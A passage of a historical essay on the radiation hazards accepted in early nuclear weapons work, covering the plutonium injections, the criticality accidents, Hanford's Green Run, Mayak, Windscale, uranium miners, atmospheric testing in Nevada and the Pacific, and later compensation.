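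Ruling out chance does not identify the cause, though. Tucker and Alvarez found no unusual heat or flooding that summer, but they did not rule out an epidemic. The geography also fits their explanation poorly. Infant mortality rose by an average of 21% (plus or minus six percentage points) in counties where project staff had measured fallout, but it rose by 13% in the state as a whole. It rose by 52% in Roswell, which is about 110 miles east-southeast of the site, although the main cloud went northeast. The data are also uncertain, since the unpublished figures that the state sent to Los Alamos put the 1945 infant mortality rate almost 34% above the published one.

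On the other hand, developing infants are especially sensitive to radiation, and many families near the site drank rainwater and milk from their own cows. If the doses from food and water were much larger than researchers have assumed, fallout could have caused some of the deaths. Rice's *Infant Mortality Downwind of the Trinity Detonation?* (2022) and Shonka's *Reply to Dapra* (2022), both letters to the journal *Health Physics*, discussed infant deaths and pregnancy outcomes. A later paper that grew out of the exchange, *Has Health Physics Contributed to an 80-y False Narrative about the Trinity Nuclear Test?*, says the question of infant mortality will remain unanswered until researchers settle the disputed doses and properly study the deaths. If the death certificates survive, researchers could check whether the extra deaths occurred along the path of the fallout cloud and whether doctors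 had recorded some other cause.

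## What radiation hazards were accepted in making the bombs?

The laboratories and factories that made the bombs exposed workers and neighbours to radiation for decades, whereas the fallout from Trinity came from a single explosion. Their managers knew that radiation was dangerous and tried from the start to limit exposure. But they also took shortcuts under wartime pressure, several of which continued long after the war.

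Staff at the wartime laboratories wore film badges so that doctors could check whether anyone had exceeded the tolerance dose of 0.1 r a day. A badge records gamma rays from outside the body, but it can't detect plutonium that has entered it. Skin stops the alpha particles that plutonium gives off, but if someone inhales plutonium dust or gets it in a cut, some of it lodges in the bones and liver and irradiates nearby cells for the rest of that person's life.

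Before 1944 nobody had handled more than specks of plutonium, so doctors had to guess at its effects from those of radium. They already had a limit of 0.1 micrograms for radium in the body, based on the deaths of watch-dial painters. For plutonium, which is much less radioactive per gram, they at first allowed 5 micrograms. They cut this to 1 microgram in 1945, after animal experiments suggested that plutonium did more harm in bone than they had assumed.

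To enforce that limit, they had to know how much plutonium a worker was carrying. They could measure traces in urine, but they did not know what fraction of the body's plutonium came out each day. If it was one part in 10,000, a worker who passed 0.0001 micrograms a day was at the limit.

To find out, doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium between April 1945 and July 1947, in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco. The first was Ebb Cade, a construction worker hospitalized after a car accident. The doctors expected many of the patients to die soon, but several lived for decades. Albert Stevens, whose doctors in San Francisco thought he had stomach cancer, turned out to have an ulcer and lived until 1966. The injections could not help the patients, and, with one doubtful exception, nobody told them what they were receiving.

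The injections produced results that helped to protect workers. The word "plutonium" was secret in 1945, but a doctor could have asked permission to inject "a radioactive substance." Asking would have taken a few minutes and perhaps lost the study some volunteers. Only three of the 18 injections took place before Japan surrendered, so the war cannot excuse most of them.

### The experiments that killed Daghlian and Slotin

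When a plutonium atom splits, it releases about three neutrons, which can split other atoms. In a small piece of plutonium, most of these neutrons escape through the surface. A reflector, a layer of metal around the plutonium, bounces some of them back. The assembly is critical when, on average, exactly one neutron from each split atom splits another, which is just enough to sustain the chain reaction.

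When plutonium atoms split, nearly all the neutrons appear at once, but about 0.2% emerge seconds later, as the fragments decay. While the reaction depends on these late neutrons, it grows slowly enough for a person to respond. If the assembly becomes slightly more reactive, the immediate neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and it grows far faster than anyone can move until the metal heats up and expands. An increase of about 0.2% in the number of neutrons passed from one generation to the next is therefore enough to turn a steady reaction into a runaway one.

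Physicists at Los Alamos built assemblies by hand to measure how much plutonium and reflector they could safely bring together. Hugh Paxton, in a history of the subject reprinted in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, explained that they worked this way "because of wartime urgency".

On 21 August 1945, a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking 4.4-kilogram tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he was working alone at night to finish an experiment from earlier that day. His neutron counters showed that one more brick would make the assembly supercritical. As he pulled his hand back, the brick slipped and landed in the middle of the stack. He pushed it off and took the stack apart, but he had received about 510 rem and died the following month. A guard in the building received about 50 rem.

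The laboratory kept using the same core. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was showing the experiment to Alvin Graves, who was due to take over his job, according to *Dr. Louis Slotin and "The Invisible Killer"* in Canada's History. Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the core. An eyewitness quoted in the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident* said that Slotin had removed the spacers that kept the two halves apart and was using a screwdriver instead. The shell slipped and closed. Slotin received about 2,100 rem and died nine days later. The seven other people in the room received between 37 and 360 rem.

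The laboratory's deputy director then suspended all hand assembly, and staff finished a remote-controlled facility in 1947. Waiting for it would have delayed the measurements by about a year, which mattered when the United States had only a handful of bombs. But Slotin could have guarded against a slip with a few minutes of setup, either by leaving the spacers in or by fixing the upper shell in place and raising the core from below, so that the parts would separate if he lost his grip.

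From 1944 to 1961, Los Alamos also set off 244 explosions containing radioactive lanthanum to check whether a bomb's explosives would squeeze the core evenly. Scientists had no other way to check this until the early 1960s. A typical explosion released about 1,000 curies into the air, according to the *ACHRE Report* by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton appointed in 1994. The lanthanum had a half-life of 40 hours, so less than 1% of it was left after two weeks.

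### Why Hanford let its fuel cool

Hanford's reactors turned a small part of their uranium fuel into plutonium. Workers then dissolved the fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. Most of the other radioactive products stayed in the liquid, but iodine-131 bubbled out as a gas, went up the stack and settled on the surrounding farmland.

The simplest defence was to store the fuel before dissolving it. With a half-life of 8.04 days, the share of iodine-131 left after *t* days is

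share left = (1/2)^(*t*/8.04)

| Days of cooling | Share of iodine-131 left | Compared with 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 590 times as much |
| 30 | 7.5% | 176 times as much |
| 60 | 0.57% | 13 times as much |
| 90 | 0.043% | the same |

Shorter cooling delivered plutonium sooner, but it raised Hanford's monthly output only briefly. Lengthening cooling from 30 to 60 days makes the next plutonium arrive a month late. After that, batches arrive at the old rate, as long as there is room to store the extra fuel. In the summer of 1945, a month's delay would have held up the Trinity test and the bombing of Nagasaki. Such a delay mattered much less once the war ended.

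According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of iodine-131 between 1944 and 1947. The National Park Service's *The Green Run* (2023) puts the total for 1944 to 1972 at 739,000 curies, so over 90% was released in those first years. In 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the weapons plants, and its safety advisers concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate." Hanford's engineers began fitting scrubbers, which wash iodine out of the exhaust gas, and lengthened the fuel's cooling time to 90 days or more. By 1949 they had cut daily emissions to a thousandth of their wartime peak while still producing plutonium.

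Secrecy kept the neighbours from taking precautions of their own. During the war DuPont, which ran the site, proposed a practice evacuation, but General Groves refused because he thought it would destroy security. In 1946 the Hanford biologist Karl Herde posed as an agriculture official to measure iodine in farmers' livestock. He told the farmers he was testing an instrument that judged an animal's "health and vigor", and held it to the thyroid while the owner wasn't looking.

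Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center later examined more than 3,000 people born near Hanford in the 1940s and found that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. This makes a large effect unlikely, although errors in the dose estimates could have hidden a small one.

The plant also contaminated the Columbia River, whose water cooled the reactors. In 1954 Herbert Parker, who had long run radiation protection at Hanford, warned that parts of the river might have to be closed to fishing. Officials worried about public relations and about revealing how much plutonium they were making, so they did not publish figures on contaminated fish until many years later. Releases to the river did not peak until the mid-1960s, although the doses were much smaller than those from iodine in the 1940s.

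### The Green Run

In September 1949, an air filter on a mountain near Hanford picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. The US Air Force now wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviet Union was making. Plutonium plants give off iodine and xenon, and the Air Force hoped to detect these gases from a distance. During practice flights over the previous year, its instruments had detected emissions as far as 15 miles from Oak Ridge but no more than two miles from Hanford, because Hanford had become so much cleaner.

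On 25 October the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which now ran Hanford, agreed to deliberately make a much larger release. Workers would dissolve "green" fuel that had cooled for about 20 days, with the scrubbers off. John Healy, a member of Parker's staff, planned the operation, which became known as the Green Run. He described it 45 years later in the Department of Energy's *Oral History of John W. Healy* (1995) and warned that his memory was fallible.

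The plan set five conditions for the weather. The outcomes below combine Healy's account with those of the Advisory Committee and the National Park Service:

| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| A temperature inversion, with warm air above cold, to hold the gas in a layer above the ground | It held at first |
| No rain, fog or low cloud | Rain fell on Spokane and Walla Walla |
| Light to moderate wind, under 15 miles an hour | The air went completely calm at about 2 a.m. |
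| Wind from the west or southwest | It blew from the south, then reversed |
| Strong dilution before the gas reached the ground | The gas lingered near the plant for several days |

Michele Gerber, a historian of Hanford, told the Atomic Heritage Foundation in an interview for *Environmental Studies* that defence officials had waited two or three weeks for a clear day. Healy remembered postponing the run for several nights. On 2 December a meteorologist gave him a forecast he considered reasonable, and he told the plant to start. He denied that the Air Force had pressured him. He was worried that if he waited, the iodine would decay and the fuel would be useless for the experiment.

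Iodine-131 loses about 8% of its activity a day, so a short wait would have weakened the experiment without ruining it. Healy also had more time than he knew, because the plant had loaded fresher fuel than he had planned for. It was less than 17 days old when dissolving began, according to records in the Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project's *Source Term Subcommittee* report. He could have waited another three days and still had fuel as fresh as the plan required. Even if the bad weather had lasted for weeks, Hanford's reactors could have supplied another batch.

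At about 2 a.m. the wind turned and began to carry the gas over the towns of Richland, Pasco and Kennewick. Healy tried to get the Air Force lieutenant out of bed to track it, but the lieutenant said he would wait until morning. The iodine was released over about 15 hours, so more than half of it had probably not yet escaped when the wind turned. Healy mentions no plan for switching the scrubbers back on if the weather changed.

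Instruments detected the gases more than 100 miles away. Near the plant, contamination of vegetation reached 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock over the long term. Healy couldn't go back to his office for two weeks because people who stepped outside picked up iodine on their shoes and set off the radiation alarms.

Nobody measured the iodine release well. The main collector failed, so Healy and a colleague estimated the release from liquid that had gathered in a sagging pipe, and got 7,780 curies. Another early Hanford report gave 4,000. Maurice Robkin, who chaired the subcommittee on releases, calculated 11,000 curies from xenon measurements and later revised this to about 9,000. He thought the true value almost certainly lay between 3,600 and 14,400. The planners had expected about 4,000. Using fuel cooled for 16 days instead of 20 would have raised the expected release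 by only about 40%, so the shorter cooling alone cannot explain a release twice the planned size.

The Green Run probably did little harm. *An Analysis of the Green Run* (1994), a draft memo by staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, put the highest individual dose at 188 millirem to the thyroid, equivalent to about 6 millirem to the whole body. If all of the roughly 100,000 people in the area had received that much, the expected toll would be 0.3 deaths, using a common estimate of one fatal cancer for every 2,000 rem summed across a population. The National Park Service nevertheless writes that the experiment caused long-term health problems for many people. June Casey, a student in Walla Walla, lost most of her hair that winter and later wondered whether the Green Run was the reason, but the estimated doses are more than a thousand times too small to cause hair loss.

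However, Healy and Parker did not know the risk was small. They were watching for harm to grazing animals and had not realized that children would take in iodine through cows' milk. Healy thought Parker would have fought the plan if either of them had known this. Even without knowing it, Parker wrote that month that his staff would resist a repeat.

The Green Run experiment also probably had little value. The Advisory Committee found no mention of it in the Air Force's classified histories of atomic intelligence. A 1952 report on detecting plutonium plants relied on Hanford's routine monitoring instead, and mentioned the Green Run only in a list of times staff had used a particular instrument.

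The committee's staff found no sign that anyone without a stake in the Green Run had reviewed it beforehand. Such a review was possible despite the secrecy, since that same year the Army's Chemical Corps asked a panel of outside experts to review its secret tests of radioactive dust as a weapon in Utah. The chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was hardly impartial, because he was enthusiastic about such weapons and had taken part in the plutonium injections in San Francisco. But the panel still raised objections about long-lived material and blowing dust. A similar panel for the Green Run could have met during the weeks of waiting for good weather.

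The public learned of the Green Run in February 1986, when journalists and local campaigners won the release of 19,000 pages of Hanford records. Government lawyers had argued that the environmental reports might reveal the secret of the bomb. The Department of Energy held back most of the technical report on the Green Run until 1989, according to Nuclear Monitor (1992). IPPNW (2023) notes that in December 1993, government auditors disclosed 12 other deliberate radioactive releases in Utah, New Mexico and Tennessee.

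### Mayak and Windscale

The Soviet Union built a plutonium plant, Mayak, in the southern Urals in under three years and started its first reactor in June 1948. In the worst of the early years, some groups of workers received an average of around 100 rem, more than three times the American wartime limit.

From 1949 Mayak's managers poured liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers and their cattle drank from. By 1956 they had discharged about 2.75 million curies, most of it in 1950 and 1951. They moved about 7,500 people away, but mostly after the heaviest discharges had ended. Later studies found that leukaemia and other cancers were more common among villagers who had received higher doses.

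Hanford stored its most radioactive liquids in underground tanks, which later leaked but kept most of the waste out of the river. Building enough tanks at Mayak before start-up would probably have delayed the first Soviet bomb by months, which Stalin's government would not have accepted while only the United States had one. But in late 1951 Mayak's managers began sending most of the waste to a small lake with no outlet, without stopping production. They could have done this two years earlier and spared the villages most of their exposure, although the lake itself became a serious hazard.

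Mayak stored its most concentrated waste in tanks. This waste heats itself as it decays and needs constant cooling. On 29 September 1957, after one tank's cooling had failed, the dried-out salts exploded with the force of tens of tons of TNT. About 2 million curies of radioactivity drifted across the countryside, and the authorities eventually evacuated some 10,000 people. Reliable gauges and a backup cooling line would have reduced output very little.

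Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale, in northwest England. Britain had built two reactors there to make plutonium. Fans cooled them by blowing air through the core and out of tall chimneys. John Cockcroft, the country's leading nuclear scientist, insisted on filters when the chimneys were already going up, so the builders had to put the filters, which colleagues called "Cockcroft's Folly", at the top, about 400 feet up.

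The reactors used graphite blocks to slow neutrons. Graphite stores energy when neutrons hit it and can release that energy suddenly as heat. Hanford's staff had met this problem in 1944, when Healy and one colleague took turns waiting in a car near the reactors in case of an explosion. At Windscale, operators released the energy by gently heating the core from time to time, but they had begun doing this less often. They had also changed the fuel to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that Britain wanted for its hydrogen bomb before an expected ban on testing. To leave more neutrons for this, they trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel's aluminium cans, and the fuel ran hotter.

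During one of these treatments, in October 1957, operators heated the core a second time because it seemed from their thermometer readings to be cooling too soon. The thermometers were not in the hottest places. On 10 October the staff found uranium burning, and the next day they put the fire out with water. The filters caught much of the radioactive dust, but about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from a few dozen to about a hundred.

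More thermometers would have cost little, but keeping the full-sized fins and treating the graphite more often would have slowed tritium production, and perhaps the hydrogen bomb. After the Windscale fire, officials threw away milk from about 200 square miles of farmland for several weeks. Healy calculated that the Green Run had contaminated about twice as large an area as Windscale while releasing a fifth as much iodine. Robkin's revised estimate put the Green Run's iodine release nearer half of Windscale's.

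### Uranium miners

The danger to uranium miners was known before the atomic age. In 1879 German doctors reported that miners in Schneeberg, where the ore contained uranium, were dying of lung cancer. By the 1930s many researchers suspected the cause was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the rock and decays into solid particles that stick to the lungs. Ventilation protects miners by carrying the gas out before many of these particles form.

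Around 1950, the US Public Health Service began measuring radon in the mines of Colorado, Utah and neighbouring states, and found levels at least as high as those in the European mines. To get access, its researchers agreed not to alarm the miners, many of whom were Navajo. They recommended ventilation in 1952. The Atomic Energy Commission bought all the ore but maintained that it had no authority over mine safety, and left the matter to the states, most of which did little. By 1990, white miners in the Public Health Service's study had died of lung cancer at nearly six times the expected rate, and Navajo miners at about three times.

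Ventilating the mines would have required fans, ducts and some extra shafts. This would have raised the price of ore, which the Commission itself set, but mining could have continued while the owners installed the equipment. Ore also did not stay scarce for long. By late 1957 the Commission expected so much of it that it was limiting its purchases, yet the federal government did not set an enforceable limit on radon in the mines for another ten years.

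## Why were nuclear weapons tested in the open air near inhabited land?

Between 1951 and 1962 the United States set off about 100 nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada, 65 miles from Las Vegas and upwind of farming towns in Utah. It already had a remote test site in the Pacific, and in 1949 its officials had ruled out testing at home except in a national emergency. The Korean War seemed to be such an emergency because it threatened to tie up the ships needed for the Pacific tests. The threat to shipping had passed by the time President Truman approved the Nevada site, but the weapons designers still wanted a site close to Los Alamos so that they could work faster.

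### The ships that could not be cleaned

The first nuclear tests after the war, Operation Crossroads, took place in July 1946 at Bikini, an atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Navy wanted to see what atomic bombs would do to ships, so it moved the 162 islanders to another atoll and anchored a target fleet in the lagoon. The new atoll proved too small and barren to support the islanders. The first bomb missed its aiming point and sank only three ships, according to *Origins of the Nevada Test Site*, a Department of Energy history (Fehner and Gosling, 2000).

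The second bomb, Baker, exploded 90 feet under water among 74 empty ships. After an explosion high in the air, most of the radioactive material rises with the hot gas. At Baker, much of it stayed in the water and spray, which fell back over the fleet and left far more radioactivity than the planners had predicted. The military's evaluation board later called the ships "radioactive stoves" that would have killed everyone on board.

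The Navy had no tested way of cleaning a radioactive ship. Sailors hosed and scrubbed the decks for about two weeks, often without protective clothing, but the radioactive material clung to paint and rust. Stafford Warren, who had also run medical safety at Trinity, saw their exposures rising and warned of "great risks of harm" unless the work ended soon. To persuade the admiral in charge, Warren showed him photographic film exposed by the radioactivity of a fish from the lagoon, which had left an image of the fish. The admiral stopped the work, and officials cancelled the third test. The Navy eventually sold nine of the surviving target ships for scrap and sank most of the rest.

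The United States was not at war in July 1946, so the Navy could have worked out how to decontaminate ships before it contaminated a fleet. It did stop the cleanup when its medical officer showed that the work was dangerous.

### How the Korean War led to Nevada

In 1947 the United States had 13 atomic bombs, none of them assembled. Three tests at Enewetak, another Pacific atoll, confirmed designs that used uranium and plutonium more efficiently, and the stockpile grew to 50 in 1948. But each series of Pacific tests needed a naval task force, and most of the country's bomb designers had to sail with it. Admiral William Parsons suggested looking for a site at home. An Air Force official thought testing there could also teach the public that the bomb "was not such a horrible thing."

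Captain Howard Hutchinson, a Navy meteorologist, studied the idea of testing at home under the code name Project Nutmeg. He concluded that tests in the southwestern desert would harm nobody if the bombs stood on tall towers and the weather was right, but that the prevailing winds would carry some fallout east over inhabited land. If the government could not accept that, he recommended the coast of North Carolina, where the wind would blow the fallout to sea. Atomic Energy Commission officials flew over the coast and found people living on almost all the suitable land. In March 1949 the Commission decided that a site at home was undesirable except in "a national emergency."

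The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, and North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. The Joint Chiefs of Staff now considered postponing Greenhouse, the next Pacific series, because they might need its ships and aircraft for Korea. Two of the Greenhouse tests would explore principles of the hydrogen bomb, so Los Alamos was dismayed. Less than three weeks after the invasion, the Commission asked the Defense Department to help it reopen the search. The military estimated that buying land on the Carolina coast would take at least a year, which left three sites that it already controlled:

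| Site | People downwind within 125 miles | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Dugway, Utah | Over 350,000 | Close to Salt Lake City |
| White Sands, New Mexico, where Trinity took place | Over 15,000 | El Paso lay just beyond the 125 miles |
| Bombing range near Las Vegas, Nevada | 4,100 | The count left out Las Vegas |

The Nevada figure was based on the bombs going off in the remote northwest of the range. A contractor then recommended the southeast, which was closer to an air base and supplies, and where hills hid the work from public roads. That site was only 65 miles from Las Vegas, less than half the 150 miles Warren had advised after Trinity. IEER's *Excerpts from documents and books*, a collection from a research institute critical of the weapons programme, concludes that logistical convenience "loomed large" in the final choice.

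On 1 August a group that included Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller thought that fallout from a 25-kiloton bomb on a tower would stay within an emergency dose limit everywhere outside a half-circle reaching 100 miles to the north and east. They did not expect to kill or hurt anyone, but accepted that people might get "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe." Fermi suggested warning people who might receive doses near the limit to stay indoors and take showers. The group also required meteorologists to predict with 99.9% accuracy that no rain would fall nearby for ten hours, a standard that a forecaster could not have shown he met even with a hundred correct predictions in a row.

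In mid-September the Joint Chiefs decided that they could spare the ships after all, and Greenhouse stayed in the Pacific. The Commission kept pressing for a site in the United States. Officials expected results from a "backyard" site to reach the weapons factories months sooner, and they did not want to depend on one distant atoll again. Truman approved one on 18 December. By then Los Alamos had found possible flaws in the Greenhouse devices and wanted to check them with a quick series of tests before Greenhouse, which one official nicknamed the "Hurry-Up Operation." The first bomb fell on Nevada on 27 January 1951, 40 days after Truman's decision.

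The haste made these first tests safer in one respect. There was no time to build towers, so the Air Force dropped the bombs from aircraft, and the first exploded more than 1,000 feet up. At that height the fireball of a small bomb does not touch the ground and draws up little soil, so little fallout lands nearby. The Commission could have limited Nevada to tests like these and kept those that produced more local fallout in the Pacific.

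Officials worked hard on the publicity. They met the day after Truman's approval and agreed that the public should "feel at home with neutrons trotting around." The draft press release devoted its whole second page to safety and named Fermi and Teller among the experts who had considered it.

### Shot Harry and the sheep

The Commission soon went back to using towers, because they let scientists place instruments precisely around a bomb. Early on 19 May 1953 it exploded Harry, a 32-kiloton bomb, on a 300-foot tower. The wind carried the cloud over St George, a Utah town of about 5,000 people roughly 135 miles to the east. Frank Butrico, the Commission's monitor there, saw his radiation readings climb and had the local radio station tell people to stay indoors, but fallout had already begun to land. The warning lasted only a few hours. Officials also stopped cars on the highways and had them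 washed.

Staying indoors reduces exposure to gamma rays, but nobody told families to stop drinking local milk. The Commission's guideline for the public was 3.9 r, equal to 13 weeks at the workers' limit of 0.3 r a week. It covered only radiation from outside the body. A decade later, Commission scientist Harold Knapp estimated that children in St George could have received thyroid doses of 120 to 440 rads from radioactive iodine.

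The Atomic Energy Commission gave film manufacturers advance notice of its tests but did not give dairy farmers the same notice. It began notifying the manufacturers after fallout from the first Nevada tests came down with snow on Rochester, New York, where Kodak made film, and Kodak complained. With the same notice, dairy farmers could have switched their cows to stored hay. Cows that ate it for 24 days would have avoided about seven-eighths of the radioactive iodine, without postponing any tests.

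Ranchers had already lost about 4,400 ewes and lambs that spring from flocks that had wintered near the test site, mostly after exposure to earlier explosions in the same series. Some of the first veterinarians to examine the animals thought their sores looked like radiation burns. The Commission blamed poor feed and cold weather. The ranchers sued, and Judge A. Sherman Christensen ruled for the government in 1956. In 1982, after seeing documents the government had since released, Christensen found that its lawyers and experts had deceived his court, and he ordered a new trial. An appeals court overturned that order, so the ranchers never got a new trial. By then, Knapp had calculated that the sheep could have received thousands of rads to the gut from eating contaminated grass.

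The Commission could have waited for steadier winds or hung its bombs from balloons, as it did for many tests in 1957. But it was reluctant to slow down. "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests," Commissioner Thomas Murray said in February 1955, almost two years after the Harry test.

### Castle Bravo

The Atomic Energy Commission tested its hydrogen bombs in the Pacific. On 1 March 1954 it exploded Bravo, the first shot of the Castle series, on a reef at Bikini. The planners expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014).

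The error came from the fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. Lithium has two natural forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus breaks into helium and tritium, and the tritium then fuses with the deuterium. About 60% of Bravo's lithium was lithium-7, which the designers assumed would be nearly inert. But the neutrons from fusion are fast enough to break that up too:

lithium-7 + fast neutron → helium-4 + tritium + slower neutron

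The lithium-7 therefore supplied extra tritium and released the neutron again, which could then split a lithium-6 nucleus. The additional fusion released more fast neutrons, which split more of the uranium around the fuel. Uranium fission provided about two-thirds of the energy and most of the fallout.

Physicists could already make neutrons this fast in the laboratory, so they could probably have measured the reaction beforehand. There is no sign that anyone proposed the measurement and was refused, so the yield error looks more like an oversight than a shortcut.

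The decision about the wind is harder to excuse. At the last briefings before the test, forecasters reported that winds at some heights were blowing toward Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles east of Bikini. The military commander, Major General Percy Clarkson, and the scientific leader, Alvin Graves, went ahead because they expected the winds to be too weak to carry dangerous fallout that far. Graves had survived the 1946 radiation accident at Los Alamos that killed Louis Slotin, who was standing beside him.

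In 1946 the Navy had temporarily moved the people of Rongelap away before exploding two bombs of about 21 kilotons each. The task force did not do the same before Bravo in 1954, although the predicted yield was six megatons, nearly 300 times as large. Fewer than 100 people were on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae, and the task force had plenty of ships. Moving everyone would have taken a day or two, and waiting for better winds perhaps a few days longer. Even if the bomb had yielded only the predicted six megatons, the same wind would probably still have exposed the islanders to heavy fallout.

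Radioactive ash, mostly pulverized coral, began to fall on Rongelap about five hours after the explosion, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014). Children played in it. Many people vomited, and burns and hair loss followed. The task force evacuated 28 American servicemen from a nearby weather station the next day, but did not evacuate Rongelap until the day after that. The Diplomat's *Ashes of Death* (2024) reports that it never evacuated the hundreds of people on Ailuk and Likiep, although it had ships close enough to help. The Atomic Energy Commission claimed that fallout had contaminated only three islands besides Bikini. Documents declassified in 1994 show that the government knew of more than a dozen affected atolls.

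Within a week, American doctors had begun Project 4.1, a secret study of the exposed islanders that also provided their medical care. Some Marshallese came to believe the United States had exposed them on purpose. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found no evidence of this, but the secrecy made the suspicion reasonable. The Rongelap people went home in 1957 and left again in 1985 on a Greenpeace ship because they feared the remaining radiation (Nuclear Museum). The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout might account for up to 1.6% of cancers among Marshallese alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae, it put the figure at 55%, according to a press report in the National Security Archive.

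Ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the area the United States had closed to shipping. They reached port two weeks later with radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. The Commission could keep its studies of the islanders secret, but it could not control Japanese newspapers or the Japanese scientists who analysed the ash.

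### Semipalatinsk and the soldiers in the trenches

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949 on the steppe of Kazakhstan, about 90 miles from the city of Semipalatinsk. It did not warn or move the villagers downwind. Over the next 13 years, it set off more than 100 weapons in the open air at the site.

In 1953 Soviet scientists prepared a much larger device there, on a tower. Andrei Sakharov, one of its designers, recalled that they recognized the fallout danger only shortly before the test. They could either drop the bomb from an aircraft, which meant months of delay, or move tens of thousands of people. They chose the evacuation, and the army trucked people out in the last days before the test. When Sakharov worried about casualties, a marshal told him that ordinary army manoeuvres killed 20 or 30 people. Some of the villagers couldn't go home until the following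 spring.

In 1955 the Soviet Air Force tested an even more powerful bomb at the site. Dropping it from the air limited the fallout, but the blast killed a soldier in a trench and a small girl in a shelter. Two years later the government opened a clinic in Semipalatinsk to study how radiation affected local people, and disguised it as a centre for brucellosis, a disease of livestock.

Both governments also sent troops into the test areas, because they expected their next war to be nuclear. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission kept American soldiers seven miles from the explosion. The Army wanted them closer, and although Shields Warren, the Commission's medical director, objected, the Commission gave way and left the soldiers' safety to the Defense Department. By 1953 soldiers crouched in trenches little more than two miles from the towers. Their exposure limit was 6 roentgens, compared with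 3.9 for the Commission's own staff.

In September 1954, the Soviet army held a nuclear exercise at Totskoye, in the southern Urals. An aircraft dropped a 40-kiloton bomb, and about 45,000 troops then fought a mock battle around the area beneath the explosion. The government kept the exercise secret for decades, which made it hard for sick veterans to explain their exposure to doctors.

American researchers found nine cases of leukaemia among 3,224 men who had taken part in a 1957 test, when they would have expected three or four. In 2000, a broader Institute of Medicine study of about 70,000 participants found a leukaemia death rate 14% higher than that of comparable servicemen, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The military benefit of using troops in the tests is also doubtful. Soldiers who knew when the bomb would explode, and trusted their officers to keep them at a safe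 distance, could not show how troops would behave under a surprise attack.

### How many cancers did the Nevada tests cause?

In 1982 Congress ordered a study of iodine-131 from the Nevada tests, but the National Cancer Institute did not publish it until 1997. The study estimated that the tests had released about 150 million curies, some 200 times as much as Hanford released in its entire history. The average American alive during the tests received about 2 rads to the thyroid, and young children who drank a lot of milk received several times more. Some of the worst-hit places were far from Nevada, in areas where rain had washed fallout onto pasture. Four of the five most affected counties were in Idaho, according to East Idaho News' *The government is paying Idahoans who got sick after nuclear bomb tests* (2026).

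The Institute's scientists projected between 11,300 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers over the lifetimes of those exposed, with a central estimate of 49,000. The range is wide because they had few fallout measurements for most counties and had to reconstruct what cows ate and where families bought their milk. They also had to base their estimate of iodine's risk largely on studies of children who had received X-rays. Most thyroid cancers are curable, so there would be far fewer deaths. But even the lowest estimate contradicts the official assurances of the 1950s.

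The 1997 study left out Trinity. A 2021 letter to Congress, filed with the article by Tucker and Alvarez, argued that legislators had relied on the study when they denied compensation to New Mexico. More recent work has combined historical weather data with modern computer models. According to the National Security Archive, it found that 28 of New Mexico's 33 counties, including tribal areas, had received more fallout than some counties elsewhere whose residents could already claim compensation. Socorro County, where Trinity took place, ranked fifth in the country for fallout. These are estimates of what settled on the ground, not of how much people swallowed or inhaled.

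### Why the tests moved underground

The National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders* credits the 1963 ban on open-air testing to the urging of scientists, who were certainly important. Bravo had made fallout front-page news, and researchers outside the weapons programme began to measure it. In St Louis a citizens' committee started collecting children's milk teeth in 1958 and found that their content of strontium-90, a fission product that settles in bone, had risen with the testing. Anyone with the right equipment could check such measurements, so the Commission could no longer simply tell the public that its classified figures were reassuring. Also in 1958, the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists.

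Public pressure contributed to a pause in testing from late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then gave both leaders a strong reason to reduce tensions. They still could not agree on how many inspections a complete ban would need, because some underground explosions looked like earthquakes. A ban on tests in the air, in space and under water was much easier to verify from a distance, and the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning these tests in August 1963. When President Kennedy recommended it to the public, he spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer. France continued to test in the open air until 1974, and China until 1980.

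Moving tests underground hindered the weapons laboratories less than the earlier urgency would suggest. They carried out a fully contained underground test in September 1957, and more than 800 of the 928 tests in Nevada eventually took place underground. Some of these leaked, and digging shafts made each test slower and more expensive. Nobody knew how to contain an explosion reliably in 1951, but the Commission could have begun learning then, and starting a few years earlier might have spared the downwind towns much of their exposure.

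### Compensation

In 1984 a federal judge found that the government had negligently failed to warn people downwind of Nevada, and awarded damages in 10 of 24 test cases. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because the law shielded such policy decisions from lawsuits, without finding that the government had been careful.

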